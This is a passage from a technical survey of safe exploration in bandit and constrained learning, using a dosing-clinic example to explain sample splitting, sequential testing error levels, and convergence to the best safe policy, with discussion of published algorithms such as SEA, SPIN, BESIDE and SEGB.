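Guo and Xu prove that the estimate becomes normal in large samples if the inverse of each action's propensity converges to some function of the context. If an action is becoming rarer, the condition applies to its inverse propensity scaled by a fixed rate. Several standard algorithms that ignore the context meet this condition if one action is clearly best and exploration declines slowly enough. Contextual algorithms can meet it by turning predicted rewards into probabilities that change only slightly when a prediction changes slightly. Always picking the action with the highest score, as LinUCB does, can violate the condition.

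The theorem allows the smallest propensity to shrink in proportion to t^(−a), for any a below 1. Guo and Xu report reliable confidence intervals in simulations, including one based on data from the mobile-health study HeartSteps. But their guarantee is asymptotic, so it does not cover a clinic that has recorded only one or two harms.

### Many tests, many looks

The risk of a false pass accumulates over repeated tests, just as it does when many candidates are tested at once. With 50 independent 5% tests of policies at the limit, the probability of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If only a quarter of the candidates are at the limit and the others are safe, the probability is still about 47%.

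Dividing the total error level α by the number of tests works only if the learner knows that number in advance. If it does not, it can use

αₜ = 6α / (π² t²)

for test number t. (Here π is the number 3.14159…, not a policy.) The sum of 1/t² over all t is π²/6, so these levels add up to exactly α however long the learner runs. The probability that it ever adopts an unsafe policy is then at most α, even if the tests depend on each other.

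Later tests become stricter. The table shows this for α = 5%, using the normal approximation for the margin.

| Test | Error level | Margin, in standard errors | Patients needed, relative to a single 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.88 | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 0.76% | 2.43 | 2.2 times |
| 10 | 0.030% | 3.43 | 4.3 times |
| 50 | 0.0012% | 4.22 | 6.6 times |

The fiftieth test needs only about five times as many patients as the first, even though its error level is 2,500 times smaller. The number t counts tests, not patients or proposals, so a learner can save error probability by testing only candidates it expects to pass.

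The clinic can also repeat the test on the same policy as data come in. If it runs a 5% test halfway through and again at the end, a policy at the limit passes at least once about 8% of the time. If it keeps testing forever, such a policy will almost certainly pass eventually, because its estimated harm rate keeps fluctuating around the true rate.

A confidence sequence allows unlimited checks. One way to build it uses the martingale from above. For a number λ > 0 chosen in advance, let

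Lₙ = exp( λ · Σᵢ (C(π) − Zᵢ) − nλ²R²/8 ).

This quantity starts at 1, and its expected next value is never above its current value. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality from one moment to a whole sequence, states that such a nonnegative quantity ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives

C(π) ≤ Ĉₙ(π) + ln(1/δ) / (λn) + λR²/8 for every n at once,

with probability at least 1 − δ. The clinic picks λ to make the bound narrowest at a sample size it cares about. Suppose it chooses 2,000 patients, all of whom receive the policy itself, so that R = 1. At δ = 5%, the margin after 2,000 patients is 0.027, the same as for Hoeffding's inequality with one planned check. After 500 patients it is 0.068 instead of 0.055, and after 8,000 it is 0.017 instead of 0.014. These margins are about 25% wider, but the clinic can check after every patient. With a single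 λ, the margin never falls below 0.0137. Combining several values of λ removes this floor at the price of a slightly wider bound.

A confidence sequence covers only one policy, so it does not replace the declining error levels. Each new candidate still needs new test data and its own share of the error level.

### An online algorithm with fresh test groups

These remedies fit together into an online version of sample splitting. The clinic treats patients in batches and never changes its rules within a batch. It knows at the start that the standard treatment has a harm rate of at most 0.10. Let u be the best upper bound it has on the harm rate of the policy it currently uses, so that u begins at 0.10. The limit τ is 0.20, and the total error level α is 5%. For each batch, the clinic does the following:

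1. **Set the share of patients who explore.** This share is p = (τ − u) / (1 − u). Even if exploration harmed all of these patients, the expected harm would be p + (1 − p) · u = τ.
2. **Fix a candidate.** The clinic uses all records from earlier batches to propose a policy that it expects to pass. In the first batch, there is no candidate yet.
3. **Assign patients by lottery.** Each patient explores with probability p and otherwise gets the current policy. A second lottery divides the exploring patients into a learning group, which gets random treatments, and a test group, which gets the treatments that the candidate chooses.
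4. **Test the candidate.** At the end of the batch, the clinic uses only the test group to compute an exact binomial upper bound on the candidate's harm rate. For the t-th test, the error level is 6α / (π²t²).
5. **Adopt or reject.** If the bound is at or below τ, the clinic adopts the candidate and sets u to the bound. Otherwise it keeps the current policy. Either way, all records from the batch become available for proposing the next candidate.

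The argument for the one-off split applies to each batch. The candidate is fixed before its test patients arrive, and their outcomes are independent given everything that happened earlier. These patients receive the treatments the candidate chooses, so the test needs no weights and no normal approximation. All the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%. If they do, every policy the clinic adopts is safe, and every patient's expected harm, calculated before the lottery, is within the limit.

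Suppose the first two batches have 4,500 patients each, and 1/9 of them, about 500 per batch, explore. In the first batch, all 500 join the learning group. In the second, 100 join it and 400 test the policy "high dose for type A, standard treatment for type B", which has a true harm rate of 0.125. The first test has an error level of 3.0%, so the policy passes if it harms at most 64 of the 400, which happens about 98% of the time. If it harms 50, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.16, and the clinic can then give the policy to everyone who is not exploring.

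The next improvement takes longer. With u = 0.16, only about one patient in 21 can explore. The policy "high for A, low for B" would need about 800 test patients for a 50% chance of passing at the second test's level of 0.76%. Even if every exploring patient joined the test group, the batch would have to include about 17,000 patients. The clinic could speed this up by returning half of all patients to the standard treatment, which would let one patient in 12 explore, but the patients returned to the standard treatment would lose reward in the meantime.

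The formula for p uses the worst case, in which exploration harms everyone. The clinic could instead put a confidence bound on the harm from exploration, but this bound would need its own share of the 5%. The clinic can also protect test patients by withdrawing the candidate as soon as it has harmed 65 of its 400 test patients, since it can no longer pass. Stopping a bad candidate early does not affect the guarantee, because it never turns a failure into a pass.

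All this relies on averaging over the lottery. If each chosen action must be safe by itself, the learner needs actions that can be changed in small steps. Khezeli and Bitar's *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* studies a linear version in which each chosen action's expected reward must stay above a threshold with high probability. The learner starts from one known safe action and combines safe actions with exploratory ones, which gradually enlarges the set of actions known to be safe.

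Working in batches slows learning, because the policy cannot respond to results until the batch ends. *Nonparametric Statistics Meets Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 University of Chicago thesis, studies how much this reduces efficiency and how many updates a learner needs for optimal learning. It gives operational constraints as the usual reason for batches, but the clinic also needs them for its safety proof. The clinic can limit the number of tests by making each batch twice as large as the last. If the first batch has 4,500 patients, ten batches cover 4.6 million patients with at most nine tests.

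### Fixed rules within an epoch

Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues (2023), in *Proportional Response*, use this doubling schedule in an algorithm for contextual bandits without a safety constraint. Each *epoch* is as long as all earlier ones together. Within an epoch, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions stays the same, so the epoch's data are independent draws given the past. The algorithm can therefore split them safely, and it does so three ways:

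- The first third trains a new model of the expected reward.
- The second third helps decide how much the next epoch should explore.
- The last third checks whether the new model still predicts the value of policies accurately.

The algorithm has a variable called "safe", which is true while the model passes this check. Here "safe" means only that the reward model is accurate enough to guide exploration. If the model class cannot represent the true rewards, the model's error eventually stops shrinking, while the error expected from sampling alone keeps falling. When the check detects this difference, the variable becomes false, and the algorithm keeps its last exploration rule from then on.

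This procedure does not limit harm. The algorithm starts by choosing all actions with equal probability, so at the dosing clinic it would give a third of the first patients the high dose before there was any evidence about that dose. A clinic could still use the same structure, with the last third used to test a candidate's harm rate.

The error levels follow the same principle as the series above. In epoch m, Krishnamurthy and colleagues use δ/(16m³) for each individual bound. They divide by the cube of m because the algorithm re-evaluates the models from all earlier epochs, so the number of bounds grows with m. If an epoch needs m + 3 bounds, the total over all epochs is about 0.33δ, which is within δ.

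The splitting here is meant to find a good final policy while also earning reward along the way. A setting ω, between 1 and the number of actions, controls the balance. On favourable problems, a larger ω improves the bound on the final policy's shortfall by a factor of up to √ω and worsens the bound on regret during learning by the same factor. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a trade-off of this kind.

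### Testing after every round on the same data

The Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) does without batches. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* introduced it in 2020 for search engines and similar systems, where the existing production system is the baseline. The constraint concerns reward only: a new policy must be at least as good as the one in use. In each round, SEA does the following:

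1. It sees a context, draws an action from the deployed policy, and records the action's propensity and reward.
2. It adds this record to its data and uses it to update a second policy, which it is learning in the background.
3. It uses all the data so far to compute a lower bound on the new policy's reward and an upper bound on the deployed policy's reward. Both are empirical Bernstein bounds with inverse-propensity weights.
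4. If the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound, it deploys the new policy, which then starts to collect data itself.

SEA thus tests each policy on the same data it learned from. The paper's safety theorem applies a bound for a fixed policy to one that the learner has just fitted to those data, a gap in the proof that sample splitting closes. The theorem also bounds the probability of deploying a worse policy only for each round separately, at 2δ, which is 10% in the experiments. Summed over rounds, this bound reaches 100% after ten rounds, and the experiments ran for up to ten million. Because SEA compares each new policy with the deployed one, a single wrong deployment would also lower the standard for every later comparison.

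SEA never deployed a worse policy in experiments on three text-classification and three document-ranking datasets, all turned into bandit problems with simulated feedback. The baseline was trained on 1% of the training data for classification and 0.1% for ranking, so it left a lot of room for improvement. The table shows the average gain over the baseline per search query after ten million queries, measured in nDCG@10, which scores the quality of the top ten results from 0 to 1. The online method, RankSVM, is a ranking algorithm that learns without a safety check.

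| Dataset and clicks | Online method | SEA without bounds | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSLR-WEB10K, perfect clicks | 0.118 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| MSLR-WEB10K, clicks biased by position | 0.073 | 0.093 | 0.063 |
| MSLR-WEB10K, near-random clicks | 0.085 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Istella-s, near-random clicks | −0.014 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With near-random clicks, SEA never deployed a new ranker. It therefore avoided the online method's losses on Istella-s, where almost 90% of the documents are irrelevant, but missed a large improvement on MSLR-WEB10K. SEA probably kept the old ranker because it could not learn a better one from the very noisy data that ranker collected. The confidence bounds were not the cause, because the version without them, which just compares the two estimated rewards, got the same result.

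The version without bounds was also safe in every experiment, and it usually improved on the baseline sooner. So these experiments do not show that the bounds prevented any harm, or that testing on the training data is safe when good candidates are rare. They do show the value of exploration. On the 20 Newsgroups text dataset with noisy rewards, SEA's final policy labelled 70% of new documents correctly, compared with 53% for a method that learned only from the baseline's data.

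Researchers working on ranking have since looked for guarantees that allow training and checking on the same data. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, a University of Amsterdam thesis, derives a bound based on how often users see each document and builds it into the training objective, so that the resulting policy is guaranteed not to do worse than the one that collected the data.

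### When harm rates drift

Fresh data also help because the patients may change over time, a problem that no split of old data can solve. Suppose a policy's estimated harm rate was 0.15, 0.16, 0.17 and 0.18 in the last four years. The average is 0.165, but a straight line through the four values predicts 0.19 for next year. With equal numbers of patients each year, this forecast has six times the variance of the average, so the clinic would need six times as many patients for the same margin.

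SPIN (Chandak and colleagues, 2020) tests such forecasts. Its candidate is the policy with the highest lower bound on forecast reward. It computes such bounds with the *wild bootstrap*, which fits a trend to the past estimates, randomly flips the signs of the deviations from that trend, adds them back and fits the trend again. Repeating this many times shows how much the forecast could vary by chance. The method works even if some periods' estimates are noisier than others, as happens when the data come from a series of different policies. The bounds are exact only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

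Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN in simulations of a recommender system whose users' interests change with the seasons and of a type 1 diabetes treatment in which the patient's response to insulin drifts. They compared it with a similar safety test that assumes nothing changes. The table shows how often each method broke the safety constraint in the recommender simulation, where the target was at most 5%. Speed 0 means no change, and higher speeds mean faster change.

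| Method | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, 25% of data for the test | 0.0% | 3.6% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| SPIN, 50% for the test | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| SPIN, 75% for the test | 0.0% | 4.6% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| Test that assumes no change | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecasts without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that assumes no change failed most often when change was slow. Slow change leaves the margin narrow and the average out of date. Fast change makes the past estimates vary so much that the test rarely approves anything. SPIN's failure rate stayed much closer to the target, though often slightly above it. SPIN also gained more than twice as much reward as the other test at every nonzero speed of change. With no change, it gained less (0.62 compared with 0.85) because it still allows for trends. In the diabetes simulation,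 the two methods gained about the same reward, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near 5%.

SPIN reuses old test data in later tests. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces error but consider it negligible compared with the error from ignoring change over time. The figures for speeds 1 to 3 support that comparison, but they do not separate the effect of reuse from the effect of the approximate intervals. Either could explain the rates above 5%.

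A clinic has a simpler option if it can bound in advance how fast a policy's harm rate changes. Suppose the rate changes by at most 0.01 per year. Data spread evenly over the last four years are on average 2.5 years older than next year's patients, so the clinic can add 0.025 to the upper bound on the average harm rate. This keeps the guarantee valid in finite samples and needs no trend model. The policy "high for A, low for B" has a slack of 0.035, so the correction would leave a margin of only 0.01 for sampling error. The clinic would then need at least 3,700 patients who received that policy for an even chance of passing a single 5% test.

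## When does the policy become both optimal and safe in the limit?

The guarantees so far limit how often a learner adopts an unsafe policy, but they don't ensure that it ever adopts a good one. For example, a clinic could satisfy all of them by keeping everyone on the standard treatment. With enough data, the clinic should also find the best safe policy, but this depends on conditions that more data alone can't guarantee.

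### What it means to converge

Let πₙ be the policy in use after the learner's n-th update and π⋆ the best safe policy. The reward converges if, for every ε > 0,

Pr( V(πₙ) < V(π⋆) − ε ) → 0 as n grows,

and the violation probability converges to zero if

Pr( C(πₙ) > τ ) → 0 as n grows.

*Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints* (Sun, 2021) calls these properties asymptotic optimality and asymptotic feasibility. Sun studies who should be eligible for a welfare programme when nobody knows in advance what each person will cost and the total must fit a budget. This has the same form as the clinic's problem, with the budget in place of the harm limit.

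Either property can hold without the other. A clinic that always gives the standard treatment has no violations but loses 0.30 successes per patient forever. If the harm limit were 0.18 and the clinic gave everyone the high dose, its reward would exceed that of the best safe policy, but every update would be a violation.

A stricter requirement is that the learner makes only finitely many violations. Suppose the violation probability at update n is 1/n. This tends to zero, but the expected number of violations is about 14 over the first million updates and grows without bound. If the probability is 1/n² instead, the expected number stays below 1.65. A count with a finite expected value is finite with probability one, so the violations eventually stop.

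Published guarantees of safety in the limit differ in strength. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (2022) proves that the number of times its algorithms choose an unsafe action grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. The share of unsafe choices therefore goes to zero, although the bound on their total keeps growing. Cho and colleagues use "asymptotically safe" in a weaker sense, to mean that the probability of a violation is at most the chosen α in large samples, so with α = 5% it may stay at 5% forever.

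The policy can also converge to the optimum when the average reward does not, because the average includes patients given exploratory treatments. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* uses the average reward, which converges to the optimum if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If a clinic has found the best policy but still gives 10% of patients a random treatment, its average reward per patient stays 0.015 below the optimum.

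### A proof for nine policies

Suppose the dosing clinic runs the online algorithm with fresh test groups and chooses among its nine deterministic policies. The limit is 0.20, so the best safe policy is "high dose for everyone", with slack s = 0.005. Let n be the number of patients in a test, all of whom receive the candidate. The tests get larger over time, with at most one test of each size, and the test of size n has error level 1/n². Hoeffding's inequality then gives the margin

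wₙ = √( ln(n²) / (2n) ) = √( ln n / n ).

The clinic proposes the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated harm is at most τ − wₙ. The proof that the clinic ends up with the best safe policy has five steps, and each step needs one condition.

1. **Every relevant action keeps being explored.** For each type of patient, the number who have tried each treatment that the best policy might use must grow without end. If patient t explores with probability 1/t, about 14 of the first million do, and the number keeps growing. If the probability is 1/t², the expected number never exceeds 1.64 and the clinic stops learning. The exploring share can therefore fall to zero, as convergence of the average reward requires, but not too fast.
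2. **The estimates are consistent.** As more patients explore, the estimated reward and harm of each policy must approach the true values. With known propensities and a stable patient population, the law of large numbers ensures this. Because there are only nine policies, all the errors eventually fall below any given size together.
3. **The proposal step finds a near-optimal candidate.** Each unsafe policy has a harm rate strictly above 0.20, so the clinic eventually stops proposing it. The best policy has slack, so its estimated harm eventually falls below τ − wₙ for good. From then on, the clinic proposes the best policy.
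4. **The test's power tends to one.** Once wₙ is at most s/2, the best policy fails only if its observed harm rate exceeds the true rate by more than s/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability at most exp(−ns²/2). These probabilities have a finite sum, so the policy fails only finitely many tests.
5. **The error level falls slowly enough.** The levels 1/n² also have a finite sum, which limits the number of unsafe policies adopted along the way. But they fall slowly enough that wₙ goes to zero, as step 4 requires.

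With probability one, the clinic therefore uses the best safe policy from some point on.

Exploration must also stay within the harm limit, even when the current policy is already close to it. The clinic can ensure this by keeping eight patients on the standard treatment for each patient assigned to exploration, which is enough even if exploration harms everyone assigned to it. The share of patients kept on the standard treatment for this purpose shrinks along with the share assigned to exploration.

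The table compares the margin in step 5 with that of a test whose level stays at 5%.

| Test patients | Margin at 5% | Margin at 1/n² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.215 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.030 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0037 |

Both margins shrink to zero as the number of patients, n, grows. If the smallest test has 100 patients, the levels 1/n² add up to about 0.01, so the probability that the clinic ever adopts an unsafe policy is at most about 1%. Levels of e⁻ⁿ would also have a finite sum, but the margin would be 0.71 at every sample size, so no policy would ever pass. In general, the margin shrinks to zero if ln(1/δₙ)/n does, where δₙ is the level of the test with n patients.

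With nine fixed policies, the clinic would settle on the right one even if the test level stayed at 5%, because it eventually stops proposing unsafe ones. The falling level matters when candidates can be arbitrarily close to the safety limit, as doses in milligrams can. The clinic might then keep proposing barely unsafe policies, and about one in twenty would pass no matter how large the tests became.

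Convergence can still be slow. With these margins, the policy "high dose for type A, low dose for type B" needs about 7,300 test patients to have a 50% chance of passing, and "high dose for everyone" needs about 527,000.

### When the best policy lies exactly at the limit

Steps 3 and 4 both use the best policy's slack. Suppose the clinic lowers its limit to 0.195. "High dose for everyone" is still safe and the best policy, but its slack is now zero. A larger sample reduces the test's margin and the sampling error in the same proportion, so a test with exact level α passes this policy with probability about α at any large sample size.

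If the levels fall as 1/n², they limit how often this policy correctly passes, just as they limit how often unsafe policies falsely pass. With tests of at least 100 patients, the probability that this policy ever passes is at most about 1%. The clinic will therefore almost certainly settle on "high for A, low for B" and lose 0.075 successes per patient indefinitely.

The clinic could instead accept any policy whose estimated harm is at most τ + wₙ. For any fixed set of nine harm rates, this works in the limit, because the policy at 0.195 eventually always passes and every policy above 0.195 eventually always fails. But the clinic doesn't know how long that will take. A policy with a harm rate of 0.196 would pass almost every test until the clinic had well over a million test patients.

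Sun proved in 2021 that this conflict is unavoidable. A property holds *pointwise* if the error probability goes to zero for each possible set of true rates, however long that takes. It holds *uniformly* if the largest error probability over all possible sets of rates goes to zero. No rule can be both uniformly optimal and uniformly feasible if the best policy is exactly at the limit, no policy with slack comes close to its reward, and the true rates could also be slightly different. A rule that is pointwise optimal and pointwise feasible, such as accepting estimates up to τ + wₙ, cannot be uniformly feasible.

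The data can't distinguish a policy at the limit from one just above it. With 10,000 patients, the standard error of a harm rate near 0.195 is about 0.004. Any rule that has a 95% chance of adopting the policy when its true harm rate is 0.195 must also have at least an 87% chance of adopting it when the true rate is 0.197. With a million patients, the clinic could tell these two rates apart, but it would have the same problem with a true rate of 0.1952.

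A rule that uses the estimates without any margin may be neither optimal nor safe. Suppose a clinic treats everyone below an age cutoff. The treatment benefits everyone but also harms some patients under 40 and some over 50, though nobody in between. If the limit on harm equals the harm caused by treating everyone under 40, the best safe cutoff is 50. About half the time, the clinic slightly overestimates that harm and chooses a cutoff below 40, so nobody in their forties gets treated. Otherwise it underestimates the harm and chooses a cutoff above 50, which is unsafe. Sun uses an example of this form to prove that the rule is neither optimal nor feasible in the limit, even pointwise.

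Sun therefore proposes two rules, each with one of the uniform properties. The first tightens the budget constraint to allow for estimation error. The second allows overspending when the added benefit justifies the cost. The choice of limit property had large consequences in a finite sample when Sun applied both rules to data from a 2008 health insurance experiment in Oregon. The rules set income thresholds for Medicaid, which could vary with the number of children, and the budget equaled the cost of the existing rule. The first rule set eligibility below the existing level, because medical costs varied so much between households that it was hard to verify that a more generous rule would fit the budget. The second raised the thresholds for many households, especially those with children.

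### Policies with a little slack

Among nine deterministic policies, the best safe one would be exactly at the limit only by coincidence. If the clinic may randomise, this is the normal case, and it happens whenever the policy with the highest overall reward is unsafe. The clinic could then increase the reward of any policy below the limit by mixing in a little more of the unsafe policy.

With a limit of 0.18, for example, "high dose for everyone" is unsafe. The best randomised policy gives the high dose to all type A patients and 11 in 14 type B patients, and the standard treatment to the rest. Its harm rate is exactly 0.18 and its reward is 0.668, compared with 0.625 for the best deterministic policy. Such mixtures are common in the theory. In a proof by Pacchiano and colleagues, the best policy in one test case takes the known safe action two thirds of the time and another action otherwise.

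Randomisation also gets around the problem, because policies with a little slack can now come arbitrarily close to the optimum. If the clinic adds slack by moving more type B patients to the standard treatment, each additional 0.01 of slack lowers the reward by about 0.021. A proposed mixture with slack 2wₙ fails the test only if its observed harm rate exceeds its true harm rate by more than wₙ, which has probability at most 1/n². The levels that make the number of false passes finite therefore do the same for the number of false failures.

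The slack lowers the reward by 0.046 with 100,000 test patients, 0.016 with a million and 0.002 with a hundred million, so the reward converges. This assumes the proposal sample is large enough for the clinic to aim for a slack of 2wₙ with an error that is small compared with wₙ.

The same approach fails for a finite set of policies if the best one satisfies the safety constraint with no slack, because there may be no policy between it and the next best. For example, a clinic that must treat all patients of the same type alike can't use mixtures of policies. In this case, no choice of margin makes its learned policy both uniformly safe and uniformly optimal in the limit.

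### Identifying the best safe action

Separate research concerns how much data a learner needs to identify the best safe action and then stop. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) introduced the BESIDE algorithm for problems in which reward and cost are linear functions of known features of each action. BESIDE works in rounds and halves its error tolerance in each. In every round, it first samples actions to learn which are safe and then samples to compare their rewards.

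BESIDE saves data by ruling out each action in the easier of two ways. Suppose a clinic compares three drugs under a harm limit of 0.20.

| Drug | Reward | Harm | Distance from the best drug's reward | Distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.05 | – | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The number of patients needed to detect a difference scales with 1 divided by the square of that difference. Showing that drug 2 has a lower reward than drug 1 would take on the order of 10,000 patients, but showing that it is unsafe takes about 6. For drug 3, the two numbers are reversed. Ruling out drug 2 on safety and drug 3 on reward, and using 44 patients to show that drug 1 is safe, therefore takes about 57 patients in total, before constants and logarithmic factors. Settling every comparison would take more than 20,000, before the same factors.

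Camilleri and colleagues also prove that sampling for only one purpose can be wasteful. In one problem, any algorithm that samples only to compare rewards needs on the order of 1/ε³ samples, while BESIDE needs about 1/ε². With ε = 0.01, that is a hundredfold difference, ignoring constants and logarithms. In their 2022 simulations with up to 100 actions, BESIDE needed up to about half as many samples as a method that first determined which actions were safe and then looked for the best one. On income and credit data, a simplified version for training classifiers needed about half as many labels as random sampling to reach a given rate of false positives among its positive predictions.

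With probability at least 1 − δ, the action BESIDE chooses has a reward within ε of the best, but its harm may exceed the limit by up to ε. This guarantee covers only the final choice, so while it learns, BESIDE may give patients any drug, including the one that harms 60% of them.

Later work removed the tolerance on the constraint and kept the one on reward. *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Carlsson et al., 2023) studied the case where the learner knows the constraints and the best policy may be a mixture. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints* (Das and Basu, 2024) extended this to constraints the learner must estimate. The latter requires the recommended policy to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ and to have a reward within r of the best.

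The goal of finding the exact optimum was dropped because of an example with three actions whose expected rewards are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The best policy always takes the first action and satisfies one of the constraints with no slack. Changing that constraint by 0.005 changes the best policy, and the number of samples needed to identify it rises to the order of 40,000. But if the first action's coefficient in that constraint rises from 0 to 0.005, the best policy takes the second action about 1.6% of the time and loses only 0.003 in reward. A learner that accepts any safe policy within 0.01 of the best doesn't need to distinguish the two cases.

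*Safely Optimal* (Das, Azize and Basu, ICML 2026) shows that this instability is a general obstacle to identifying the exact optimum. The paper derives lower bounds on the number of samples any algorithm needs to find a safe policy within ε of the best. These bounds cover both unrelated actions and linear models, with several constraints at once. The paper's algorithm, PRUNE, plugs its current estimates into the lower bound to work out which actions would be most informative if those estimates were correct, and samples accordingly. Two stopping rules determine when it has enough data to recommend a policy.

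Das and colleagues prove that PRUNE is asymptotically optimal, but in this literature the term usually describes the number of samples, not the policy. It means that the expected number of samples approaches the lower bound as the permitted error probability δ goes to zero, which does not ensure efficiency at δ = 5%. For known constraints, the bound that Das and Basu build on is proportional to ln(1/(2.4δ)), so reducing δ from 5% to 0.5% roughly doubles the minimum number of samples.

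Accepting a small loss of reward does not always remove the instability. At the clinic with nine deterministic policies and a limit of 0.195, raising the harm rate of "high dose for everyone" from 0.195 to 0.196 reduces the best safe reward from 0.70 to 0.625. A learner that must perform well in every round also can't stop when it is close enough. In *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*, Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama (2024) show that not knowing the constraints makes some seemingly easy problems hard for such a learner.

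### When the model of harm is wrong

More data corrects sampling error but not a wrong model. Suppose the true probability of harm is 0.001 times the square of the dose in milligrams, so the highest dose that keeps this probability within a limit of 0.20 is about 14.1 mg. Higher doses work better. The clinic assumes that harm is proportional to dose and fits this model to data from equal numbers of patients on 5 mg and 10 mg, whose true harm rates are 0.025 and 0.10.

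With unlimited data, the best-fitting line through zero has a slope of 0.009 per milligram. According to this line, the highest safe dose is 22.2 mg, but the true harm rate at that dose is 49%.

If the clinic tests this dose using a confidence interval for the slope of the line, the dose passes after a small reduction for sampling error. As the sample grows, the interval shrinks around the wrong slope and the clinic becomes more certain of a false conclusion. The algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues relies on a model in the same way. It checks whether an action would meet the constraint for the worst parameters in the linear model's confidence set, so its guarantee fails if no parameters of that model describe the true outcomes.

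If the clinic instead gives 22.2 mg to a fresh test group and counts the harms, the dose fails, as it should. But if the clinic keeps basing its proposals only on the 5 mg and 10 mg patients, it will keep proposing 22.2 mg, the dose will keep failing, and the clinic will never leave its baseline, even though 14 mg would be safe. An independent test can therefore protect patients from a wrong model without leading to a better treatment.

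Adding the test patients to the data would help. With equal numbers of patients on the three doses, the fitted line puts the highest safe dose at 10.2 mg, which would pass the test but is still well below the best dose. If harm levelled off at high doses instead of accelerating, the line could overstate the harm of the best dose. The clinic would then never propose that dose, so the test would not correct the error.

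The policy converges to the best one only if the model used for proposals becomes flexible enough to describe that policy as data accumulate. A learner can check its model, as the algorithm of Krishnamurthy and colleagues does for reward. Freezing the exploration rule after a failed check limits the damage but does not repair the model.

### Actions that the baseline never takes

If the clinic gives every patient the standard treatment, its records will look the same whether the high dose would harm 19.5% of patients or all of them. Without further assumptions, the clinic can't distinguish these cases with any estimator, however many patients it treats. Its estimates for the standard treatment converge, but step 1 of the proof fails for the high dose, and the clinic's reward stays 0.30 below the best reward.

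Methods that learn in the background before they act depend on the baseline policy to try different actions. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* describes its algorithm, SEA, as able to find an optimal policy, but SEA deploys a new policy only after the baseline's data provides evidence that it is better. If the baseline always takes the same action in a given context, the inverse-propensity estimate assigns zero reward to every other action, so SEA may never deploy a new policy.

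The clinic has to give some patients the new treatment deliberately, unless it uses a model to fill in the missing data and risks the errors above.

### When the learner knows the odds in advance

Prior knowledge can make this kind of exploration safe in every round. *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that knows the probability distribution from which each action's reward was drawn. Each reward stays fixed once drawn, so trying an action once reveals its reward exactly. The learner also has a safe action that always gives a reward of zero. In each round, it chooses a lottery over the actions, and the lottery's expected reward, given what the learner knows, must be at least zero. This safety constraint applies to the reward rather than to a separate cost.

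In one example, four unknown actions have expected rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2. The learner may not try the action with −1 on its own, but it can take that action with probability 2/3 and the action with 2 with probability 1/3, because the expected reward of that lottery is zero. Promising actions therefore let the learner explore unpromising ones safely. The learner should not try the two promising actions alone first. If both turned out to be negative, it would have no positive expected reward left to offset further exploration and could only play the safe action.

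The SEGB algorithm mixes a promising action with the best of the unpromising ones and gives the unpromising action the highest probability that is safe. As soon as it finds an action with a positive reward, it mixes that action with each remaining one until it has tried them all, and then always plays the best. If it runs out of promising actions without finding a positive reward, it plays the safe action forever.

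Bahar and colleagues prove that as the number of rounds T grows, SEGB earns as much as any algorithm that respects the constraint. For large enough T, its total expected reward is at least

1 − K · (1 + γ/b) / T

times the highest possible, where K is the number of unknown actions, γ is the size of the most negative expected reward, and b is a lower bound on the positive reward that SEGB uses to pay for exploration. With K = 4, γ = 2 and b = 1, the guaranteed share is 99% after 1,200 rounds.

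"Optimal" here means the best that a safe algorithm can achieve, which is not always the best action. An excellent action may remain untried because the learner can no longer explore it safely. In the example, this would require both promising actions to be negative, which has a probability of less than 0.4% if the rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

The constraint holds with certainty in every round, but only under the assumed distributions. If those are too optimistic, a lottery that the learner considers safe can have a negative expected reward. The optimality proof also assumes that the unpromising actions can be ranked so that each is at least as likely as the next to exceed any given reward. Without such a ranking, an optimal algorithm still exists, but the one Bahar and colleagues describe has a running time that grows exponentially with the number of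 actions. Because one try reveals an action's reward, the learner has no sampling error to control and does not need to split its data. A patient's outcome is noisy, and Bahar and colleagues leave noisy rewards to future work.

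## What do methods that use confidence sets guarantee without splitting?

A learner with noisy data can also use the same patients' data to choose a policy and certify it, if the confidence bounds hold for every policy simultaneously. The chosen policy's bound is then valid however the data influenced the choice. The proof for sample splitting needs a valid bound for only one policy, but the learner has to fix that policy before seeing the test data.

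The usual way to get such bounds is to estimate the unknown numbers that determine harm, rather than each policy's harm separately. Suppose the clinic computes a set Q of possible harm functions that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For every policy π, let U(π) be the largest expected harm of π under any function in Q. Whenever Q contains the true function, U(π) is at least C(π) for all policies simultaneously. A learner that uses only policies with U(π) ≤ τ therefore violates the safety constraint with probability at most δ.

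### One set for all policies

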